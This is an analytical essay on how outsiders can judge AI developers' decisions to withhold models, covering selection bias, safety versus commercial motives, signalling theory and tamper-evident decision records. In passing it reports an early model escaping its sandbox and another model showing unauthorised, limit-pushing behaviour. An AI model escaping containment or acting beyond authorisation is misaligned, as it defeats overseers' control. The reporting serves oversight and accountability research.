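Outsiders can also reach wrong conclusions without any psychological bias, because they see only some of the cases. Suppose developers consider 100 risky systems. They hold back 90 and release 10, and 5 of the released systems cause harm. An observer who sees only the releases finds that 50 per cent of them caused harm, while someone with the complete list finds that 5 per cent of all the decisions ended in harm.

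Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A customer can use the 50 per cent to see how dangerous these releases were. A regulator who used it to work out how often the developers' decisions led to harm would think their judgement ten times worse than it was.

Neither figure measures how much harm the developers prevented. If the 90 systems they held back would have been harmful as often as the 10 they released, holding them back prevented 45 harmful releases. The number could be as high as 90 if the developers were good at picking out the worst systems, or zero if the testers mistook harmless quirks for dangers.

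The visible rate of harm can rise even when fewer releases cause harm. Suppose the next year developers consider another 100 risky systems and release only 4, of which 3 cause harm. Harmful releases have fallen from 5 to 3, but the rate among releases has risen from 50 to 75 per cent. A newspaper that followed only the rate would report that the industry was becoming more reckless.

Real observers cannot easily tell which releases were risky, and this may push the figure in the other direction. If developers also released 190 ordinary systems that did no harm in the first year, the public would see 5 harmful releases out of 200, or 2.5 per cent. That would make the 10 risky releases look much safer than they were.

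### Announcing only the flattering decisions

Developers can hide embarrassing decisions as well as creditable ones, which makes safety work look better than it is. Suppose a company's testers give serious warnings about 20 models. The company holds back 5, releases the other 15 anyway, and discloses only the warnings about the 5. To outsiders, it seems to have heeded every warning, when it heeded only one in four.

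Accidents would only partly correct this picture. If 3 of the 15 models cause harm and journalists discover the earlier warnings, outsiders will know of eight warnings, five of them heeded. They won't learn about the other 12, because nobody investigates releases that went well. The share of warnings the company appears to have heeded will fall from 100 to 63 per cent, still far above the true 25 per cent. A warning ignored without consequence leaves as little public trace as a model shelved without announcement. Unpublished clinical trials distort medical evidence in a similar way.

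There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out. A company that never talks about its safety decisions loses credit for its restraint and escapes blame for the risks it takes, in proportions that outsiders cannot know. A company that publicises only its restraint gets the credit and still escapes the blame, so comparing the two companies by their announcements would favour the one with better publicity.

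### How far this applies to AI developers

None of the experiments, election results or factory studies covered AI developers or the people who judge them, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. That inference is safest for outcome bias, which appeared in decisions about both medicine and money and held up in a replication with about 35 times as many people as the original. The voting results are a weaker guide, because a company's safety budget does not depend on county voters. Repenning and Sterman studied companies, but mostly ones whose problems recurred often enough for staff to learn from them.

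Individual cases provide direct evidence that AI companies sometimes decide not to build or release a system without telling the public. The public learned that Google had turned down a financial firm's lending project because Reuters asked. Such cases prove that outsiders miss some decisions, but not how many. The percentages in the worked examples are invented.

Evidence that developers announce results selectively is mixed. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox, and OpenAI disclosed the reporting fault in its released GPT-6.2 models. But OpenAI gave no figures when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers clearly publish some unflattering results, but these disclosures are weak evidence of how many they withhold.

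Measuring the bias would require a list of every serious warning inside a company, written down before anyone knew how the release would turn out, along with what the company did about it. The list would have to include the releases that went ahead and did no harm, which companies have the least reason to mention and outsiders are least likely to ask about.

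## Telling a safety reason from other reasons

When a company says it held back an AI system for safety, that may be its only reason, one of several, or not a reason at all. Companies also hold back models because they lack the chips to run them, because the models perform worse than expected, or because lawyers object. Outsiders can seldom observe the motive directly, but they can work out what else would probably be true if the company had another reason, and look for evidence of it.

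### Six rival explanations

| Other reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Outages, usage limits or closed sign-ups at the same time; a release soon after new chips arrive | Spare capacity; limits on what people may do with the model, not on how much they use it |
| High running cost | A release soon after the company finds a cheaper way to run the model | Customers willing to pay more than the model costs to run |
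| Poor quality | Test users who prefer the existing product | Better results on ordinary work, with faults that mainly endanger other people |
| Legal exposure | A lawsuit or new law; a restriction that applies only in some countries | The same restriction where the company faces no legal risk |
| Protection from copying | A ban on competitors; limits on bulk use | Competitors among the first users |
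| Publicity | An announcement timed for a funding round or political meeting; claims nobody can test | A decision the company tried to keep quiet; published results that embarrass it |

A company may withhold a model to prevent copying, because a competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This explanation fits Claude Mythos Preview badly. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the first partners included Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. Anthropic may have forbidden its partners to train on the output, but a company worried mainly about copying would be very unlikely to choose a rival as one of its first partners.

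Poor quality is harder to distinguish from danger. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful to customers but also more likely to push past a limit, whereas a model that was simply bad would have been worse at its tasks too.

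OpenAI may not have chosen when the news of that cancellation came out, because The Wall Street Journal broke the story. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, which could suggest a publicity motive. But it also came a day before OpenAI's developer event, an awkward time to admit to a cancelled launch.

### The dispute over GPT-2

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, some AI researchers thought it a wise precaution and others dismissed it as a PR stunt. The critics could cite the attention OpenAI received, the students who soon reproduced the model and the lack of visible harm after its release. The lack of visible harm is weak evidence about motive, because when OpenAI withheld the model in February, it did not know what would follow the full release in November.

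In its defence, OpenAI published its test results, including evidence that the danger was smaller than it had feared, and then released the model for free. A company that only wanted people to think its technology was frighteningly powerful would have had little reason to do either.

Some publicity also served the safety purpose. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the US Congress in June 2019 that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that it did much good in this case because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent. A precedent has to be public, so the press coverage is weak evidence of a marketing motive.

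The decision is not strong evidence of a safety motive either, because OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019 and gave up no sales by waiting.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Critics of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement made two different charges, that the company exaggerated the model's abilities and that it had reasons other than safety for restricting the model.

Marcus made the first charge in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had run a test with the sandbox turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt that "we were played". In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport saw solid incremental progress in the model's score of 83.1 per cent on a cybersecurity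 benchmark, up from 66.6 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Those scores also mean that the new model failed about half as often.

An outside test shows the difference more clearly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. That is a moderate gain, but Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Marcus was therefore right to doubt an immediate threat to well-protected systems, but the danger to weakly protected ones was real.

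In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" but thought that people alarmed by it were right about the problem. He wrote that the security company AISLE had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper public models. This weakens the case for withholding a model that finds flaws, but does less to weaken the case for withholding one that turns them into working attacks, which Schneier considered harder.

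Defenders of the restriction cite the flaws Anthropic published and the thousands more that its partners found. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the decision on the day Anthropic announced it, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He also wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" (quoted in The Decoder). The flaws are good evidence that the model was dangerous, but they don't show that Anthropic held it back for that reason.

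The second charge concerned capacity and cost. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported a growing suspicion that Anthropic could not have handled the extra demand. The company denied this and said its motive was purely safety. Online commenters quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* guessed that the model was extremely expensive to run and perhaps not much good at other work.

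Anthropic did have a shortage of computing power. In April Axios reported that the company's users were running into tighter limits and periodic outages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that the company had planned for its computing power to grow tenfold in a year, or about 1.8 times a quarter. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter.

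The defenders' last argument is that Anthropic gave up sales. According to a summary published with the interview, Amodei said that withholding the model had hurt the company commercially. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a commentator who put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of December and $30 billion three months later. If Mythos Preview would have raised sales by 10 per cent from that later level, Anthropic lost about $500 million in revenue over the nine weeks before it released a comparable public model. But if Anthropic had no spare chips, it could have served the new model only by serving less of its existing ones, and the loss would have been much smaller.

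Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, according to its launch announcement. The donations are the clearer sacrifice, because credits cost a company less than their face value and can attract future customers.

Some details are hard to explain by a shortage of chips. Anthropic set a price for partners who used up their credits, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It could have sold the model to everyone at that price, or a higher one, and let the price limit demand. Instead, in June it chose partners whose software was widely used and required them to meet security standards before giving them access. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A shortage also doesn't easily explain the filters on Fable 5, since they diverted so few sessions to the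 weaker model.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had a genuine safety reason and that the chip shortage made it easier to act on. Its capacity plans from March 2026 might show whether it would have held the model back even with plenty of chips.

### OpenAI's shortage in September 2026

OpenAI gave different reasons for different limits on GPT-6 Astra. Its block on creating exploits was a safety measure. It also limited access at launch to a handful of business customers, reportedly to gain time to add computing capacity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). European buyers faced a further obstacle because Astra had no EU data zone, an arrangement for handling customers' data within the European Union (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*). Counting every limit on Astra as a safety measure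 would therefore overstate OpenAI's restraint.

On 10 September, a week after the launch, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan. Thibault Sottiaux, its head of product, said this was because the plan put the most strain on its systems. Cheaper plans and the programming interface stayed open. The limit fell on the heaviest users regardless of what they were doing, as one would expect in a shortage, and OpenAI openly gave a shortage as the reason.

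In the same week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might co-ordinate a voluntary slowdown with its competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported the two pieces of news together. OpenAI had already confirmed pausing some training runs, and training can use chips that would otherwise serve paying customers. A pause for safety could therefore have eased the shortage as well. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it moved any chips between the two uses.

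Some outsiders suspected a purely financial motive. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* argued that OpenAI was failing to meet investors' expectations and used the August pause as an excuse, because a shortfall blamed on prudence would look more temporary than one blamed on incompetence. Another participant agreed with the objection that current training hardly affects current revenue, which comes from models already on sale. In September, OpenAI was turning away customers at $200 a month, which also counts against the theory because it suggests the company did not need an excuse for weak demand, though it might still have needed one for high costs.

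### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, but becomes less so as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. Readers want to believe the true value, but the company wants them to believe a value 0.1 higher, because danger makes its technology look powerful. Readers cannot trust an exact number, since the company would always add a little. They can trust a vaguer statement of whether the danger is below or above 0.3. Readers then guess the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a true value of 0.3, the company wants them to believe 0.4,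 which is halfway between those guesses, so it has no preference between the two statements. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower one and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers learn nothing from even the vaguer kind of statement.

An action can be more convincing because it is difficult. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers cannot see which applicants are more productive, but the more productive ones find education easier. A degree can identify them even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it is too hard for the others to be worth getting. The difficulty has to differ between the two groups, because employers cannot use a degree to tell applicants apart if everyone finds it equally worthwhile.

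Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $20 million to an AI company, and releasing a model would earn it $50 million. A company indifferent to safety will release the model, because the earnings exceed the value of the reputation. A company that would also pay $40 million to avoid the likely harm will hold the model back, so outsiders can tell the two companies apart. If the model would earn only $5 million, both companies will hold it back for the sake of their reputations, and outsiders learn nothing. Outsiders therefore need to know how much a company gave up, and they can't rely on the company's own estimate, because either kind of company could exaggerate it.

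### What silence gives away

Silence can also be informative. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, every seller with better goods has a reason to prove it. The remaining silent sellers then have worse goods on average, so buyers lower their estimate, and the best of those sellers disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, and buyers correctly assume that anyone who stays silent has the worst goods.

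By this argument, because OpenAI did not publish test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, readers should suspect that the scores would not support its account. The suspicion is reasonable but weak, because a company may also withhold detailed results that could help attackers, competitors or people suing it.

The argument for assuming the worst of a silent company fails altogether when outsiders do not know that it had a decision to explain. A company that has announced nothing may have shelved no models, shelved one for lack of customers, or released one against its testers' advice.

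Ronald Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1985. Suppose half of all companies have a safety record, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the other half have none. Outsiders cannot tell a company with no record from one that is hiding a bad record, so they judge all silent companies alike. Companies that score above about 41 publish their records, and those that score lower stay silent because outsiders then rate them higher than their records would justify. If only one company in ten has a record, the cutoff rises to about 49, and almost half of the records stay hidden.

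### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much each piece of evidence should change a probability. In an invented set of 200 decisions to withhold a model, 100 had a safety reason and 100 a commercial one. Before seeing any evidence about a particular decision, an outsider should put the chance that it had a safety reason at 50 per cent.

Suppose companies make 100 decisions for safety reasons and 100 for commercial ones, and publicly announce a safety reason for 80 of the safety decisions and 40 of the commercial ones. The chance that an announced safety reason is genuine is then 80 in 120, or 67 per cent. The announcement helps only because companies with a commercial reason make it less often. If they made it just as often, the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

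Suppose investigators also find independent evidence of waiting customers, such as signed contracts, in 60 per cent of safety cases and 10 per cent of commercial ones. Among the announced decisions, 48 safety cases and 4 commercial ones have such evidence. The chance of a safety reason in these cases is 48 in 52, or about 92 per cent. The same result can be reached using odds. The announcement multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 2, and the evidence of customers multiplies them by 6, which gives 12 to 1.

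This calculation assumes that, among both safety cases and commercial ones, companies with waiting customers are no more likely to announce a safety reason than companies without them. In practice customers demand explanations, which could make an announcement more likely. If every company with waiting customers announced a safety reason, 60 safety cases and 10 commercial ones would fit the same evidence, and the chance that the true reason was safety would be 86 per cent.

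The outsider's starting estimate matters more. With the original figures, an outsider who thinks that only 20 per cent of such decisions have a safety reason would end up 75 per cent confident that this one does. Two people who agree about all the evidence on Mythos Preview can therefore still disagree about Anthropic's motive if they trusted the company to different degrees beforehand.

### When both reasons are real

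The example also assumes that each decision had a single reason. Suppose Harbour, the invented lab, expects to earn $10 million from its coding model. It expects $6 million in extra support costs and is willing to give up $7 million to avoid the danger to hospitals. Neither reason alone would stop the launch, but together they outweigh the earnings, so the decision depends on both. If the support costs and the amount Harbour would give up for safety were each $12 million, the hospitals would be equally protected, but Harbour would cancel the launch even without the safety concern.

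OpenAI's August pause may have had several motives of this kind. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may value a reputation for caution. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and argued that without it even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Keeping those researchers is good for business and may also be good for safety, because some of them may find the next dangerous fault.

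When a company holds back a system partly for safety and partly for business reasons, it is harder to predict how long the restraint will last, because the business reasons can disappear while the danger remains. OpenAI has arranged for large amounts of new computing capacity from the second half of 2026. As it arrives, limits that existed only because computing capacity was short should end, and any that OpenAI keeps will be easier to attribute to safety.

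## Recording a decision to hold back

Much of the dispute over why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview depends on facts that its managers knew in April 2026, such as how many spare chips the company had. Memories of those facts will fade, and some of the managers will leave. Even a short record written on the day of the decision would preserve the facts.

### What to write down

Commey proposes a release memorandum for developers who are deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In it, developers state the period the decision covers, list the groups it affects, and estimate each group's chance of getting the capability with and without a release. They also give evidence of how well each group could turn access into harm or protection, and define what should prompt a review of the decision before the next generation of models. Commey's examples are new weights from a foreign developer,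 a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

The memorandum suits a finished model, but it has no fields for a training run that stopped halfway, a model that staff still use, or the views of people who disagreed. The table below adds them, with invented entries for Harbour, the hypothetical lab that shelved its coding model.

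| Entry | What to state | Harbour's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the decision took effect and when someone wrote it down | Decided 14 May, written 15 May |
| System | A fixed name and the stage of development | Coding model H-3, fully trained |
| Previous plan | What the company would otherwise have done | Launch on 10 June; forty signed customers |
| Options considered | Every serious option, including those rejected | Launch with a filter; launch to security teams only; no launch |
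| Test results | Figures, methods and number of attempts | Novices broke into a test network in 9 of 20 attempts with H-3 and 1 of 20 without |
| Threshold | The rule and its version, or a statement that no rule applied | Safety framework, version 2: no launch above 5 in 20 |
| Decision-maker | Who had the final say and who could overrule them | Chief executive; the board could overrule |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, by role, and why | Head of sales: a filter would have been enough |
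| Expected substitutes | Who else will offer the capability, when, and how likely that is | One rival within six months, 60 per cent |
| Internal use | What staff may still do with the system | Twelve engineers, on machines without internet access |
| Reopening | Events or a date that would force a new decision | A filter that cuts break-ins to 2 in 20; an equal model from a rival; otherwise 1 November |

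The previous plan helps readers judge whether the decision changed anything. Readers can later check the forecast about substitutes against what happened. If rivals regularly release substitutes sooner than Harbour predicts, readers can give less weight to its next claim that holding back delayed such a system by six months.

Dissent shows how close a decision was. A sales manager's complaint that the danger was exaggerated is also evidence that the company gave up something it wanted. People might be more willing to have their objections written down if the record identifies them by role instead of name, though in a small company everyone will know who held the role.

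Real announcements contain fewer than half of these entries. In its statement of 7 August 2026, OpenAI named Astra, stated the threshold, reported a conclusion it had reached the night before and described the work it was pausing. It gave no test figures, earlier launch date, rejected options or dissenting views, and did not say who made the decision.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Dario Amodei said the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These statements include the length of the delay and a time for review, but no test of what progress would satisfy the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's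 shares rose on the news, and a company that gains from announcing restraint has more need of a record that others can check.

### Why write the rules first

Managers who set a limit after seeing the results can choose one that the model meets. If Harbour's testers count nine break-ins and the managers then pick a limit of ten, H-3 goes on sale. Writing the limit down before testing prevents this, although managers can still order an easier test or argue about what counts as a break-in.

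Astra is a good test of how tightly such a rule binds. In 2025, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of any model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its stricter controls and let the rest continue. This is defensible because the commitment required OpenAI to specify safeguards, not to finish installing them everywhere. But the commitment did not mean that all work would stop, as a reader might have assumed from the word "halt".

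The rule still had some effect. Axios described the slowdown as something the framework required, and OpenAI published its finding within a day of reaching it. The rule required OpenAI to do something, but the company could decide how much to stop and for how long.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a revision on 18 August, 11 days after disclosing that Astra might already have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to both Astra and the hack.

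A company's leaders can also overrule its advisers. At OpenAI, the leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, make the final decision and can act without the group. The board of directors can reverse the leaders' decisions. An entry that names only "the company" as the decision-maker would not show whether the leaders followed the advice, which is often what later readers most need to know.

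### Rules that depend on rivals

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI's reason was that such a release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own precautions could achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer, sharing information to support that claim.

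Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus said the clause signalled that none of OpenAI's safety promises was "carved in stone". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it useful that companies shared their reasoning, but worried that they would play down particular risks just as their models came close to posing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the new version clearly better than the old one, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

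Under the requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, OpenAI can lower them almost to the level of the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could drop to 4. If a newcomer then releases one rated 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The requirement not to raise overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. The public acknowledgement may be the most valuable condition, because it would record when OpenAI loosened its safeguards.

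On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment from its first safety policy, published in 2023, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that no company could achieve some of the safeguards alone. A RAND report described one security standard as "currently not possible".

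The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report a further justification. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. This is a problem for any written rule, because a company may keep the rule but distort the test result if an honest one would be burdensome enough.

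The change reduced trust in Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse. They viewed the change more favourably after a closer reading, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old promise also had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", but a later version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

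Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that case and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that the company may pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic has since paused some training and delayed a model. Outsiders have less to measure each pause against than they did before Anthropic dropped its earlier promise.

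Anthropic does keep a good record of its safety policy itself. Its policy page lists dated versions with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026). The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a decision record that cites "our safety policy" without a version number could refer to any of them.

### What drug regulators knew and doctors did not

Medical researchers have already tested what a complete list of trials can reveal. A company that wanted to use a drug trial to win approval in the United States had to register the trial and its main measure of success with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA therefore knew about trials that never appeared in a medical journal. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records with journal publications in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), which covered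 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Among the published trials, 48 of 51 (94 per cent) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51 per cent) in the FDA's files. The drugs' average effect looked 32 per cent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The drugs still worked better than a placebo in the FDA's data, so the journals had exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had failed to submit bad results and how often journals had rejected them.

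Public registration has since become standard, because leading journals began to require it in 2005 and US law followed in 2007. It seems to have reduced the share of trials that report a benefit. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of heart treatments that one US institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, which researchers had registered publicly. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

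The most important lesson for AI is that the register has to include every large training run from its start, before anyone knows how the model will turn out. A list of only the models that companies say they held back would be selective, like a list of only the trials that companies say went well. If a company registers 30 runs and releases 22 models, outsiders know to ask about the other eight. Perhaps five failed technically, two became part of other models and one was too dangerous to release.

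Turner and colleagues could spot the 11 trials published as if they were positive because each company had named its main measure in advance. A developer could likewise register the safety tests it will use to decide on a release, which would make it harder to drop a test that the model fails.

Some parts of the comparison are weaker. A trial has a start date and a fixed plan, but one base model can lead to dozens of later versions, and somebody has to decide which ones count. A project that nobody started would never enter the register. Enforcement is also difficult. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that researchers had reported the results of only 41 per cent of 4,209 trials to the US register within the legal deadline.

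### What the law requires

No such register exists for AI, and current laws mostly apply when a company releases a model or something goes wrong. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. If staff still used a shelved model, it could appear in the summaries of internal risk that the largest developers send to the state, but the public would not see those summaries.

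SB 53 does more to preserve a record of the rules. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include a made-up safety reason for shelving a model. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with the law, so a change to their better-known voluntary policies might not trigger the duty to explain it.

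New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If a company cancels a model before it causes an incident, the company has nothing to report under the 72-hour rule.

Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time they put it on the market. They must explain why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. These conditions are similar to the reopening entry in Harbour's record, but they apply to decisions to go ahead. A company that never markets a model would not normally have to submit a report.

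Public rankings give companies little extra reason to record a decision to hold back. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100, based mainly on what they disclosed about their flagship models, so a company has little to gain by describing a model it shelved. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of that drop may reflect new questions and newly added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse. The large American developers finished in the middle, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a sign that they want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a good one.

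Anthropic has imposed on itself the closest thing to a duty to report on unreleased models. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If it finds between reports that it is using such an internal model, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. It also discloses where it has removed text from the public version of a report. In March 2026 Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that explained its decisions to proceed in this structured way. But the promise would not cover a model that Anthropic had shelved so completely that not even its own staff used it.

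### Sealing a record

A company can keep a record private and later prove when it wrote it. Harbour finishes its record on 15 May and adds a random string of 32 letters and digits. It runs the text and the string through SHA-256, a public formula that turns any text into a 64-character code, and publishes the code that day. A year later it publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can then run the formula again, and if the codes match, the text is the one Harbour held on 15 May.

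This hash commitment works because changing even a comma produces a completely different code, and no two texts are known to have the same code. The date is only as reliable as the place of publication, so Harbour should use a site where it cannot backdate a post.

The random string stops a rival from guessing the sealed text. Suppose the rival suspects that the text is a standard sentence giving one of 20 models, one of 365 dates and either "shelved" or "released". There are 14,600 such sentences, and without the random string, a laptop could run them all through the formula in well under a second to see which one matches. Adding the string means the rival must guess it too, which is hopeless.

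Harbour could still cheat by sealing contradictory texts. It could write in one that it shelved H-3 because of the danger to hospitals, and in another that it launched H-3 because the tests were reassuring. Later it would open whichever made it look better and never mention the other. Forecasts are even easier to fake. Ten yes-or-no predictions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a company that seals all 1,024 can later open the correct one and appear to have foresight.

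A numbered log prevents this. Each entry contains its number, its date, the code of the sealed record and a code calculated from the entire previous entry. If Harbour alters entry 12, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. Harbour would have to rewrite entry 13 and every later entry, and anyone who had saved the latest code would notice. Browsers such as Chrome rely on public logs built on a similar principle to expose fraudulent website certificates.

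The log also needs a rule that companies must open every entry by a set date. A company that filed 1,024 predictions would then have to reveal all the wrong ones or leave 1,023 entries visibly sealed. Someone outside the company should run the log, and each company should have only one log, because a company with two could abandon whichever became embarrassing.

None of this shows that the text was true. If Harbour shelved H-3 because of its running costs but wrote on 15 May that the reason was safety, the codes would still match perfectly. The log also cannot show that Harbour entered every decision or kept the model shelved afterwards. But a dishonest company has to choose its lie on the day of the entry, before it knows which lie will be useful, and put it in writing where colleagues who know the truth may later read it. An outside assessor should compare the text with computer logs and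 interviews.

### When disclosure is dangerous

The main objection to such records is that they could tell rivals and attackers what is possible. A group that learns that an AI model has broken into hospital networks may try harder to do the same, knowing it can be done. In Commey's model, would-be users put in more effort when a capability seems more valuable, and more effort leads them to a substitute sooner. If a disclosure raised the rate at which attackers find substitutes from 0.95 to 1.2 a year, their chance of still lacking one after a year would fall from 39 to 30 per cent. The higher rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real effect.

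Some entries are more dangerous to disclose than others. The date, the decision-maker and the dissent are of almost no use to an attacker. Test results can be harmful if they describe a method, and revealing that an unexpected capability exists can be harmful even without further detail. Harbour could report 9 break-ins in 20 attempts without explaining how any of them worked. The chemists who discovered that their software could design nerve agents similarly published the warning but withheld the molecules.

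Time also reduces the danger, at least in computer security. In July 2026 tests cited by Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a record of hacking ability unsealed after a year would usually reveal little that attackers could not learn from a model they had downloaded. But instructions for making a pathogen might have to stay secret indefinitely.

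A company could instead file the full record confidentially with a regulator. This would help the regulator supervise AI developers, but it would not correct what everyone else believes about them. With the antidepressant trials, the FDA had complete files and could judge the drugs correctly, while doctors read journals in which 94 per cent of trials looked positive. A government archive of every laboratory's most dangerous findings would also attract spies, which is another reason to leave working methods out.

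The two approaches work better together. Harbour could publish the code on 15 May, send the regulator a full record without the attack methods within a month, and open the public version after a year. If it needed longer, it could ask the regulator for an extension, and the log would show the request. The hospitals should be told about their weak points straight away, without waiting for any of these steps.

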